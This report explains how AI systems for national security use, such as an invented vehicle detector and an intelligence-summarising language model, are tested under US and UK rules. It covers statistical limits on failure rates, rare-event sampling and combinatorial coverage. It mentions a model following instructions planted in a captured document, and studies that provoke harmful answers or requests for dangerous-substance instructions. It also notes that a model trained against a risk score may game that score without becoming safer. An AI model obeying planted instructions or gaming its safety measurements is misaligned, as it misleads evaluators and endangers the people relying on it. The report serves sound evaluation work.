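# Testing AI systems on intended and unintended inputs before national security use

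## The systems, their inputs and what the rules require

Test and evaluation means collecting evidence about how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging that behaviour against stated criteria. Armed forces did this for aircraft, radios and munitions long before they bought artificial intelligence (AI). AI is harder to test because nobody writes out the rules that turn its inputs into outputs. Developers fit a model to examples, and they learn how it handles inputs unlike those examples mostly by trying them. Military and intelligence agencies also have opponents who gain from finding inputs that make the system fail. Evaluators therefore have to judge a system on both the inputs its designers intended and the unintended ones it will also receive.

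Most of the public documents on the subject are American. The US Department of Defense counted 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The department's January 2026 AI strategy puts speed of adoption first.

### Two example systems

The rest of this report uses two invented systems as examples. The first detects vehicles in drone or satellite images. It returns a set of boxes, each with a vehicle type and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Operators see only the boxes that score above a threshold they choose. With a lower threshold, the system finds more vehicles but also raises more false alarms. Its real counterpart is Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017. According to GAO, Maven picks out objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual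 activity in near real time.

The other example is a language model that summarises intelligence and proposes options. A staff officer gives it a folder of reports and a question. It returns a summary and a short list of possible actions, and the officer decides what to do. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to make the most advanced commercial models broadly available to national security staff "without delay".

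The two systems fail differently. The detector can miss a lorry or label a bus as a missile launcher. The language model can leave out a warning that a report is doubtful, invent a detail, or follow an instruction that an enemy planted in a captured document.

### Training data and the operating envelope

To train the detector, developers collect images in which people have marked the vehicles, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its boxes match the marks. The developers hold back some of the images for testing. Because these come from the same collection as the training images, a good score on them is evidence of how the detector will perform on similar images, but it is little evidence of performance on other kinds. Developers train a language model on a vast amount of text and then tune it on examples of good answers. A government that buys the finished model may never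 see the text it was trained on.

A system's operating envelope is the declared set of tasks and conditions for which it is considered fit. The detector's envelope might list the sensor, altitude, regions, seasons, vehicle types and purpose of the search. The language model's envelope might list the languages, document types and questions that officers may ask. An intended input falls inside the envelope and comes from ordinary, good-faith use. Any other input that can reach the system is unintended, whether it results from an accident, changed conditions or an adversary's deliberate actions.

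An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training data, whether or not it lies inside the envelope. People often confuse "out-of-distribution" with "outside the envelope". If a programme office declares the detector fit for winter use but nobody collected winter images to train it on, an image of a snowy scene is inside the envelope but still out-of-distribution.

| | Like the training data | Unlike the training data (out-of-distribution) |
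|---|---|---|
| **Inside the operating envelope** | Detector: a dry road in summer, from the declared altitude. Language model: a routine patrol report in English. | Detector: the same road under snow, where the envelope includes winter and the training images do not. Language model: a report in a declared language that was rare in the training text. |
| **Outside the operating envelope** | Detector: a city car park, common in the training images, where the envelope covers open country only. Language model: a question about treating a wound, a subject plentiful in the training text but not a declared task. | Detector: a thermal image from a sensor bought after fielding. Language model: a garbled radio transcript in an undeclared language. |

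The snow-covered road is probably the most dangerous of these cases, because the operator is following the rules and the paperwork contains no warning. The detector may well perform accurately in the city car park, but nobody has set a standard for cities, such as how many false alarms are tolerable where most vehicles belong to civilians. More images and retraining can move snow into the left-hand column, but moving cities into the upper row requires a decision, preferably one based on tests.

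An adversarial input is one chosen to make the system fail, and it can fall in any of the table's four cells. For example, a crew might drape a patterned net over a lorry on a dry road in summer. The season, altitude and sensor all match the envelope, and the scene looks much like the training images, but the input is still unintended because an opponent designed it. The same is true of a misleading sentence in an otherwise routine patrol report. Keeping operators inside the envelope therefore gives only partial protection.

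### How often inputs occur, and what counts as right

The operational profile is the set of frequencies with which different inputs occur in real use. It matters because an average score depends on the mix of inputs behind it. If condition *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of use, and the system fails on a share *f*ᵢ of the inputs in that condition, the failure rate in use is

*F* = Σ *p*ᵢ *f*ᵢ

Suppose the detector misses 4% of vehicles on bare ground and 30% on snow (the figures are invented). In a test set where 2% of the vehicles stand on snow, the overall miss rate is 0.98 × 4% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 4.5%. In a northern winter where 60% of the vehicles stand on snow, the same detector's miss rate is 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 30%, or about 20%.

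In war, the enemy partly chooses the profile. A commander who notices that vehicles on snow often go undetected will move them over snow, and the miss rate will rise towards 30%. If white sheets over the vehicles defeat the detector altogether, the miss rate will rise further. Evaluators therefore also want to know the worst-case performance, which is how badly the system performs on the least favourable input in a stated set. They also need a measure of coverage, which is the share of a defined set of conditions that the tests have exercised, because the formula cannot be used for a condition whose *f*ᵢ nobody has measured. Some measures of coverage, such as t-way coverage, count combinations of conditions.

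All of these figures depend on a way to tell failure from success, which testers call the test oracle. It is the rule, reference answer or judge that decides whether an output is acceptable. The detector has a fairly good one. Evaluators compare its boxes with boxes that people drew, and might count a match when the overlap is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover together. But people can mark only the vehicles they can see, so a well-hidden vehicle that both the labeller and the detector miss is not counted as an error. A field trial with vehicles parked at known positions removes that problem but costs much more.

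An oracle for the language model is difficult to define because many different summaries of one folder are acceptable. Evaluators can list the facts and caveats that any summary must contain, ask experienced analysts to grade the output, or use a second model as the judge, though that model then needs testing too. Proposed options are even harder to grade because competent officers disagree about them and nobody observes what would have followed from the option not taken. A precise-looking score for this part of the system deserves some suspicion until users know who or what did the grading.

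### What a testable claim must name

The claim "the detector is robust" is too vague to test. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), a robustness assessment must specify the object being assessed, the behaviour in question and its acceptance criterion, and the condition under which the behaviour must hold. The paper's example is an image classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy when noise of a stated severity affects the test images.

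For the detector, a claim in this form might be that version 3 of the model, at a threshold of 0.6, will find at least 90% of vehicles longer than four metres, with no more than one false alarm per square kilometre, when snow covers the ground and the sun is up. A test can refute this claim, and if the detector passes, the result is evidence about snow in daylight. Fog would need a separate claim and test because, as Owotogbe and colleagues stress, evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness under every other kind. A claim about attacks also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can know and do.

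Defining what is being tested takes some care, because the staff officer uses a whole system, which includes the language model, the software that fetches and converts the documents, and the standing instructions sent with every question. Faults can arise between these parts even when each works correctly by itself. If the converter drops the footnotes from a report, the model will summarise the report without its caveats, and testing the model alone will not reveal the fault.

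The available evidence also depends on what the evaluator may inspect. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish black-box access (entering queries and observing outputs), white-box access (also inspecting the model's parameters and intermediate computations) and "outside-the-box" access, which can include code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results. An evaluator who cannot see the training data can only guess whether a given report belongs in the left or right column of the table above. Agencies that buy commercial language models will often be in this position.

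The paper draws 43 requirements for robustness audits from a review of 74 studies and reports a survey of 128 practitioners on whether those requirements are relevant and practical. About 81% of the practitioners' ratings expressed agreement. Their responses also led to one addition, on external components and supply chains, which applies directly to bought-in models. Nobody has yet evaluated how well the requirements work in real audits. The three-part form of a claim still seems sound, since a test that lacks any of the parts has no definite result.

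### Developmental and operational testing

Defence establishments divide testing into two broad kinds. In developmental testing, engineers check during design and construction whether a system meets its specification, often part by part and in conditions they control. In operational testing, people like the eventual users perform realistic tasks with the complete system, and others play the enemy where the task calls for it. Developmental testing of the detector could involve running it over 50,000 labelled images, while operational testing could involve giving it to analysts during an exercise and measuring whether they find more vehicles with it than without it. A detector that does well in the laboratory can still do badly in the exercise, for example because the analysts stop looking at its boxes after a morning of false alarms.

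American rules assign oversight of developmental and operational testing to different officials. For weapons with autonomous functions, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for operational testing and approves the operational test plans of major programmes. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes the director's office as the Pentagon's independent authority on whether new weapons work, and covers a June 2026 GAO warning about the office's ability to keep up.

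### Directive 3000.09

This division of duties comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must undergo realistic developmental and operational tests that provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The tests must also show that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, or else stops the engagement or requests operator input.

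The directive covers unintended inputs. Its definition of failure includes human error, software faults, jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Testers must analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour and confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the system on new input data. After the initial operational tests, changes to the system require further testing, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its surroundings that also require it. Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. An approved weapon needs a new review if there is a substantial change in its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures, which together come close to describing its operating envelope.

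The directive sets no numerical thresholds. AI must be robust "according to design requirements", so much depends on how well those requirements are written. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and each programme's officials must decide what is acceptable. This approach can be defended, since a defensive gun on a ship and a drone hunting vehicles on a road hardly need the same error rate. But it also means that two programmes can both comply while presenting very different amounts of evidence.

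The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons. It covers the vehicle detector when the detector is part of a weapon, for instance when it cues targets for the operator of an armed drone. It appears not to cover a detector that only helps analysts count lorries, or the language model, even if an officer chooses a target from the model's list of options.

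### NSPM-11

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, closes part of that gap. It applies across the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role, and it requires them to assure that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defined each word:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, "without failure, under given conditions".
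- Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions".
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives.

Reliability in this sense concerns intended inputs, and evaluators can measure it inside the operating envelope. NSPM-11's definition of robustness goes further than earlier policy. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which Directive 3000.09 restates, call for testing "within those defined uses" for which a system is meant. An evaluator could follow that principle without testing beyond the envelope, but NSPM-11 requires testing there too.

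It is unclear how far outside the envelope testing should go. Of the three parts of a claim, the memorandum's definition supplies the object (a system) but no particular condition or acceptance criterion, and the possible circumstances outside an envelope are unlimited. The definition in the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which the European Defence Agency reproduces in a document on trustworthy AI, is broader. It requires performance to hold "under any circumstances", which no finite set of tests could show. Under a workable reading of NSPM-11, evaluators would name some conditions outside the envelope and set a lower bar for each. For example, the detector might be allowed to miss most vehicles in thick smoke, provided that its confidence scores fall and the operator can tell that something is wrong.

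Controllability depends on people as much as on software, so a test of it has to include people. For the language model, the test would check whether an officer notices a bad summary in time and whether anyone can then withdraw the system. The rules also require agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Without this requirement, a supplier could replace the model overnight, and the test results would describe a version no longer in use.

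The memorandum gave the Secretary of War (the administration's secondary title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09. It gave the Secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security.

No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the latest public statement of how the Pentagon must test autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in March, dates the latest version to January 2023. It also notes that the Secretary must tell the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, though that notice need not be public. Nguyen and Horowitz, two former officials, wrote in June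 in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that an update was already expected before the memorandum; its content was then unknown. Meanwhile the Pentagon is preparing to field autonomous weapons on a larger scale. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that a new command for unmanned systems is due to begin operating by October 2027.

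The standard testing methods have not appeared publicly either, but this is weaker evidence of delay, because the order was to submit them to two White House officials "at appropriate classification levels" and publish them only "where appropriate". The methods may exist and be secret. Outsiders have definitions of reliability and robustness but no official account of how the agencies measure them.

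### The British rules

Britain's counterpart is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It governs the ministry's AI in general, so both example systems would come under it. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the policy's five principles as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. *The UK's AI Principles*, British training material on those principles, separates reliability from robustness much as NSPM-11 does. Its aim for robustness is more modest, however, because the system need only handle inputs outside its design "without failing catastrophically", which is probably easier to test than a sustained level of performance. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates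 British military flying, told those it regulates that it could not yet be prescriptive about how to verify AI in aircraft unless designers reduce the risk through the architecture of the wider system.

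## How low a failure rate random testing can prove

The American rules leave each programme to decide what failure rate is acceptable. Once officials have chosen a rate, the most direct way to show that a system meets it is to test the system on inputs drawn at random from expected use and count the failures. Lower rates take more tests to show, and for rare failures the number soon exceeds what anyone can run.

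### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of inputs, and testers run *n* independent random tests without seeing a failure. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of the time would get through 100 tests cleanly about 37% of the time, so 100 clean tests are poor evidence against a 1% failure rate. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper limit:

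(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the system might still fail 1,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show it. If one test fails, the limit rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and supporting a claim of one failure in a million uses then takes about 4.7 million tests.

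Measuring a rare failure rate takes more tests than showing that it is below a given limit. About 300,000 tests without a failure are enough to show that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, takes about ten million tests.

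Random testing is practical for much of what the vehicle detector does. Checking that it finds 90% of vehicles, for example, takes only hundreds of test vehicles per condition. It is harder to test for errors so grave that they must be very rare, such as labelling a school bus as a missile launcher in a system that cues weapons.

### The classic arguments about very high reliability

Engineers met this problem in aircraft software decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running one copy would wait, on average, about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

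Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, allowed one exception. Testers can compress years of use into a short test if the system receives inputs rarely and they can run each one quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, the same reliability target would take 32 years of testing for a system that receives one input an hour, and about 16 months for one that receives one a day. But Butler and Finelli also pointed out that testers must check every answer, which often takes longer than producing it. The exception may therefore not help with the staff officer's language model, even if it answers only a few questions a day. If an analyst needs ten minutes to grade a summary, three million summaries take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 analysts.

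Long tests are still needed even when testers fix the faults they find. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined failure data from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was about 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was about 70 times the estimate at that point. Testers tend to find the faults that cause failures most often early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

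The same paper gives a rule for what to expect after a clean run. An observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure should put the probability of surviving a further *t* hours at

*R*(*t*) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify 50% confidence that the next thousand will be failure-free, and very little confidence that the next million will be.

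The same limit applies to physical trials. In the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars must travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers do. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles without a death, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover in about 12.5 years. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would support a comparable claim.

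Littlewood and Strigini argue that the lowest failure rate that testing can prove depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), written some 20 years after their original paper, they complained that other writers had credited them with hard limits of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Ashmore, writing from inside the British defence establishment, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He adds that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

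### What earlier evidence can add

Testers rarely start from complete ignorance. They may know how an earlier version performed or how well the developer's previous products turned out, and Bayesian statistics offers a way to count that knowledge. In the model that Littlewood and Strigini use, two numbers, *a* and *b*, describe the observer's prior belief. They work roughly like *a* failures already seen in *b* hours of earlier testing. After *t*₀ further hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

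*R*(*t*) = [(*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*)]ᵃ

A large *b* can replace a great deal of new testing, but testers need a basis for choosing it. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, when testers can test it for only a thousand. In one of their examples, an observer who gives the system that even chance after a failure-free test had already given it about a 46% chance before the test, so nearly all of the final confidence came from the prior belief.

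That belief might rest on the developer's record. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes out of eight, this probability is 90%, so the observer should still expect one new product in ten to fall short. This estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones in every respect that matters, and nobody has a good way to measure that. The assumption needs separate evidence if a detector has been retrained on different images or a supplier has replaced a language model with a larger one.

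Anyone relying on expert judgement also has to allow for the expert being wrong. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues for treating such doubt formally. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses but can say nothing about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the probability of failure on the next use could be slightly above 1%, with nearly all of it coming from the expert's doubt rather than the claimed failure rate.

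A second safeguard can lower the reliability that the software must reach. Under guidelines for British nuclear plants in the early 1990s, for example, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. An officer who checks the detector's boxes is a second safeguard of this kind. But if the detector and the officer each miss one error in 1,000, together they will miss one in a million only if their mistakes are independent. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Similarly, a blurred image may well cause both the detector and the officer to make mistakes.

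### How the premises fail in national security use

The zero-failure bound holds only if testers draw inputs from the operational profile, run independent trials, leave the system unchanged, use a correct oracle and keep the test data from the developer. National security use makes all of these conditions harder to meet.

The operational profile is the hardest to secure because the enemy helps to set it. Suppose a detector finds all 3,000 vehicles in a test, 60 of them on snow. The upper limit on its overall miss rate is 0.1%, but the limit on snow is about 5% because only 60 vehicles were tested there. If the enemy moves every vehicle onto snow, only the 5% limit still applies. If the enemy hides vehicles under white sheets, which no test included, the tests give no limit. An opponent who searches for failures will also find them far sooner than random sampling would. MIT Lincoln Laboratory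 (2021), in advice written for the Pentagon, notes that evaluators in contested settings often do not know the true distribution of inputs. It recommends reporting results separately for different conditions and revising the test set when expectations about the threat change.

Trials are often not fully independent. The 3,000 test images may come from 30 flights, and haze or a sensor fault can affect every image from one flight. If the system always succeeds or fails on all the images from a flight together, the testers effectively have 30 trials, and the limit rises from 0.1% to nearly 10%. The steps in one run of an AI agent are also not independent, because an early mistake can affect later steps.

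Systems change routinely in war. Retraining the detector, moving its threshold or replacing the software that converts documents creates a new system, and strictly speaking the count of clean tests returns to zero. Directive 3000.09 calls for weapons that engineers can rapidly reprogram on new data. This makes sense against an adaptive enemy, but it means that each test result applies for less time. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. An agency that applies old results to a new version relies on an argument that the change did no harm.

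In their later paper, Littlewood and Strigini observe that when fast computers allow very long simulated tests, doubts about the oracle and the test equipment begin to limit confidence. If graders notice only half of the language model's failures, 3,000 apparently clean tests support an upper limit of 0.2% on the failure rate. If the grader is another model with the same blind spot, more tests will not reveal the fault. The definition of failure also affects the result. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts incidents by multiplying measured failure rates by the expected number of queries, and repeats the calculation under different definitions of failure. For the staff officer's model, the forecast could depend heavily on whether leaving out a caveat counts as a failure.

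Scores are too high on test data that a developer has seen, because the developer may train on the data or keep adjusting the model until the score improves. MIT Lincoln Laboratory warns that once developers receive a test set, even to run their own evaluation, evaluators should no longer treat it as unseen. Competitions create a related problem. Suppose 20 firms submit detectors that each fail on slightly more than 0.1% of inputs, and their failures are unrelated. Each detector has an almost 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, but the chance that at least one does so is about 64%. If a programme office picks that detector and reports that its failure rate is at most 0.1%, the report will be wrong. The office should test the winner again on fresh data.

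### Withheld data and the NIST platform

One remedy is for a neutral body to hold the data and run the models itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched such a platform, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Organisations may volunteer datasets or models. NIST keeps the test data from model developers, runs every model on the same data and publishes the scores. It also plans to publish measures of uncertainty and, eventually, to run hundreds of tests, with enough security to hold sensitive but unclassified operational data (NIST, 2026). Agencies would still need a separate facility for classified imagery.

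The platform began with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the tests contain 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on checking genetic variants and 3,000 on recognising public safety events in images. The last is closest to the vehicle detector's task. NIST scores the tests with different error measures, but if an evaluator marked each trial as a pass or a fail, passing every trial would support failure-rate limits of about 0.5%, 0.03% and 0.1%, respectively. Those limits would apply only to inputs like those in each test. NIST's *FAQs* caution users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

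Withholding test data therefore addresses only one premise. It does not make the sample resemble battlefield conditions, and developers who submit many versions can still learn something from the scores. Even so, a government buying a commercial language model may never see its training text, so it has more reason to trust a score on withheld questions than one on public questions.

### Sampling where failures are common

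Testers can reduce the number of runs by choosing failure-prone inputs more often than they occur in use and then correcting for the difference, a method called importance sampling. If an input has probability *P* in use and *Q* in the test, each failure on it counts as *P*/*Q* of a failure. For instance, if snow is 25 times as common in the test as in use, a miss in snow counts as 1/25 of a miss.

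Kim and colleagues applied the idea to school mathematics problems in which a program varied the names and numbers. Their method starts with evenly spread samples, finds the values that appear in the problems the model gets wrong, samples those values more often and repeats. It matched the precision of ordinary random testing with up to 156 times fewer runs because the failures clustered. In one problem about juggling balls, one fraction was 2/7 in about 82% of the errors made by the model gpt-oss-20b. But an enemy who discovers such a value can use it in every input. The corrected failure rate is also only as accurate as the assumed profile *P*.

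A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so testing each question once can also miss rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. They then altered the models' internal activity to make harmful answers more common and corrected their estimates for the change. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

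*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates failure rates without using a separate, less safe version of the model. Its method repeatedly moves computing effort towards half-written answers that seem likely to end in the rare failure. It chooses these answers using the model's internal signals, so it too requires access that a government buying a commercial model may lack.

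### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Sometimes testers see no failures but can measure how close the system came to one. Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly researchers at the AI company Anthropic, use these measurements in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to forecast what will happen when a model receives far more queries than it did in testing.

They begin with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces a specified bad behaviour. A query with a chance of one in 10,000 will probably look safe if a tester tries it once, but the tester can often calculate its probability from the model's own word probabilities. The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), and keep the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, suggests that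 the logarithm of the share of queries above a score will often fall along a nearly straight line. If *S*(*ψ*) is that share, the researchers fit

ln *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*

and extend the line. In a deployment of *n* queries, the riskiest query should have a score near the point where *S* = 1/*n*, which is *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

In an invented example, the riskiest query in every 100 has an elicitation probability of about 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in every 1,000 has one of about 10⁻⁴. If the forecast follows a straight line, each tenfold increase in queries divides the size of the exponent by the same factor, here 6/4, or 1.5. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. Testers would almost certainly not see the behaviour among 1,000 queries, but it would be a practical concern at 100,000.

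Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make an unsafe system look ready, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the extreme-value method.

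The researchers never extended a forecast by more than three orders of magnitude, and they drew test and deployment queries from the same source. They did not study users who change their queries in response to the model, which is what an enemy would do.

Later work found the method less reliable on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used prompts from real conversations that the dataset's labels marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They attribute such errors to random variation among the highest scores, a tail that curves away from the straight line, and a rare kind of input missing from the sample. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attack prompts made up 0.32% of the inputs. A sample of 44 prompts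 contains none of them about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 nearly always contains some. No method of drawing the line can account for a kind of input missing from the sample, unless the model's behaviour on common inputs gives some clue to it.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They fine-tuned models on the forecast error itself, which cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to protect a password. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. Evaluators therefore need measurements not used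 in training.

Researchers disagree about which estimation method to use. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) found that importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation from a small model's internal values, though both did better than plain random sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a way to score such estimates for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Schwarzer and Niekum chose extrapolation partly because importance sampling works by provoking many failures, some of which are dangerous even in a test. This danger matters more for an agent connected to live military networks than for a model that only writes summaries.

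## How much of the operating envelope a test set covers

Random tests fall mostly on common conditions. If vehicles on snow at dusk make up 0.1% of the detector's expected use, a random sample of 1,000 test vehicles has about a 37% chance of including none. To avoid such gaps, testers can list the conditions that matter and choose tests to cover them.

### Classes, boundaries and combinations

Testers can't try every altitude or lighting condition, so they first divide each factor into equivalence classes, which are ranges of values that they expect the system to treat alike. They might split altitude into four bands and test one altitude in each. They then add boundary values, which lie at or just beside the edge of a band, because programmers often make mistakes there, such as writing "below 3,000 metres" when they meant to include 3,000.

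Some faults appear only when conditions combine. A detector might work in snow or at dusk but fail when it snows at dusk. A test set has full *t*-way coverage if it contains every possible combination of values for every set of *t* factors. The four tests below give full 2-way coverage of three factors with two values each.

| Test | Ground | Light | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bare | Day | In the open |
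| 2 | Bare | Dusk | Under trees |
| 3 | Snow | Day | Under trees |
| 4 | Snow | Dusk | In the open |

The four tests cover every pair of values but only four of the eight possible combinations of all three factors. They would miss a fault that occurs only with snow, dusk and trees together, because no test combines all three.

The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Suppose a programme office describes the detector's envelope with ten factors: ground cover, light, haze, altitude, viewing angle, vehicle type, vehicle colour, shelter, spacing between vehicles and background clutter. If each factor has four levels, there are

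- 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 full combinations,
- 45 × 4² = 720 pairs of values, since ten factors form 45 pairs, and
- 120 × 4³ = 7,680 triples of values, since ten factors form 120 triples.

Each test image has one value for every factor, so it contains 45 pairs and 120 triples. Covering all the pairs therefore takes at least 720/45 = 16 images, and all the triples at least 7,680/120 = 64. Testers could reach these minimums only if no pair or triple appeared twice, which is impossible with ten factors of four levels each. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) suggest allowing up to two or three times the minimum, which here means up to 48 images for pairs and 192 for triples. Testers also have to exclude combinations that cannot occur, such as dense tree cover on open sand.

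One image per pair is weak evidence for a system that fails only some of the time. By the zero-failure bound, a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%. Testers need 29 images of a pair without a miss to put an upper limit of about 10% on its miss rate. If 40 images cover all the pairs once, 29 differently arranged sets, or 1,160 images, would be enough. Testing that many is still practical, but each limit applies to the mix of other conditions in those sets, not the mix in real use.

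### Evidence from ordinary software

Testing pairs or triples makes sense only if few failures depend on more factors than that, and there is good evidence that this is true of ordinary software. Kuhn and his colleagues counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure in 329 error reports from a NASA data system, and compared the results with earlier studies. One of these studies covered recalled medical devices, and 109 of its 342 reports contained enough detail for a count. Testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws in those 109 reports, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.

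Pairwise tests were less effective on the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. They exposed over 80% of two kinds of planning error but only about half of the faults in the program's engine and interfaces. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all 4-way to 6-way combinations for very strong assurance, and adds that even this does not guarantee finding every defect.

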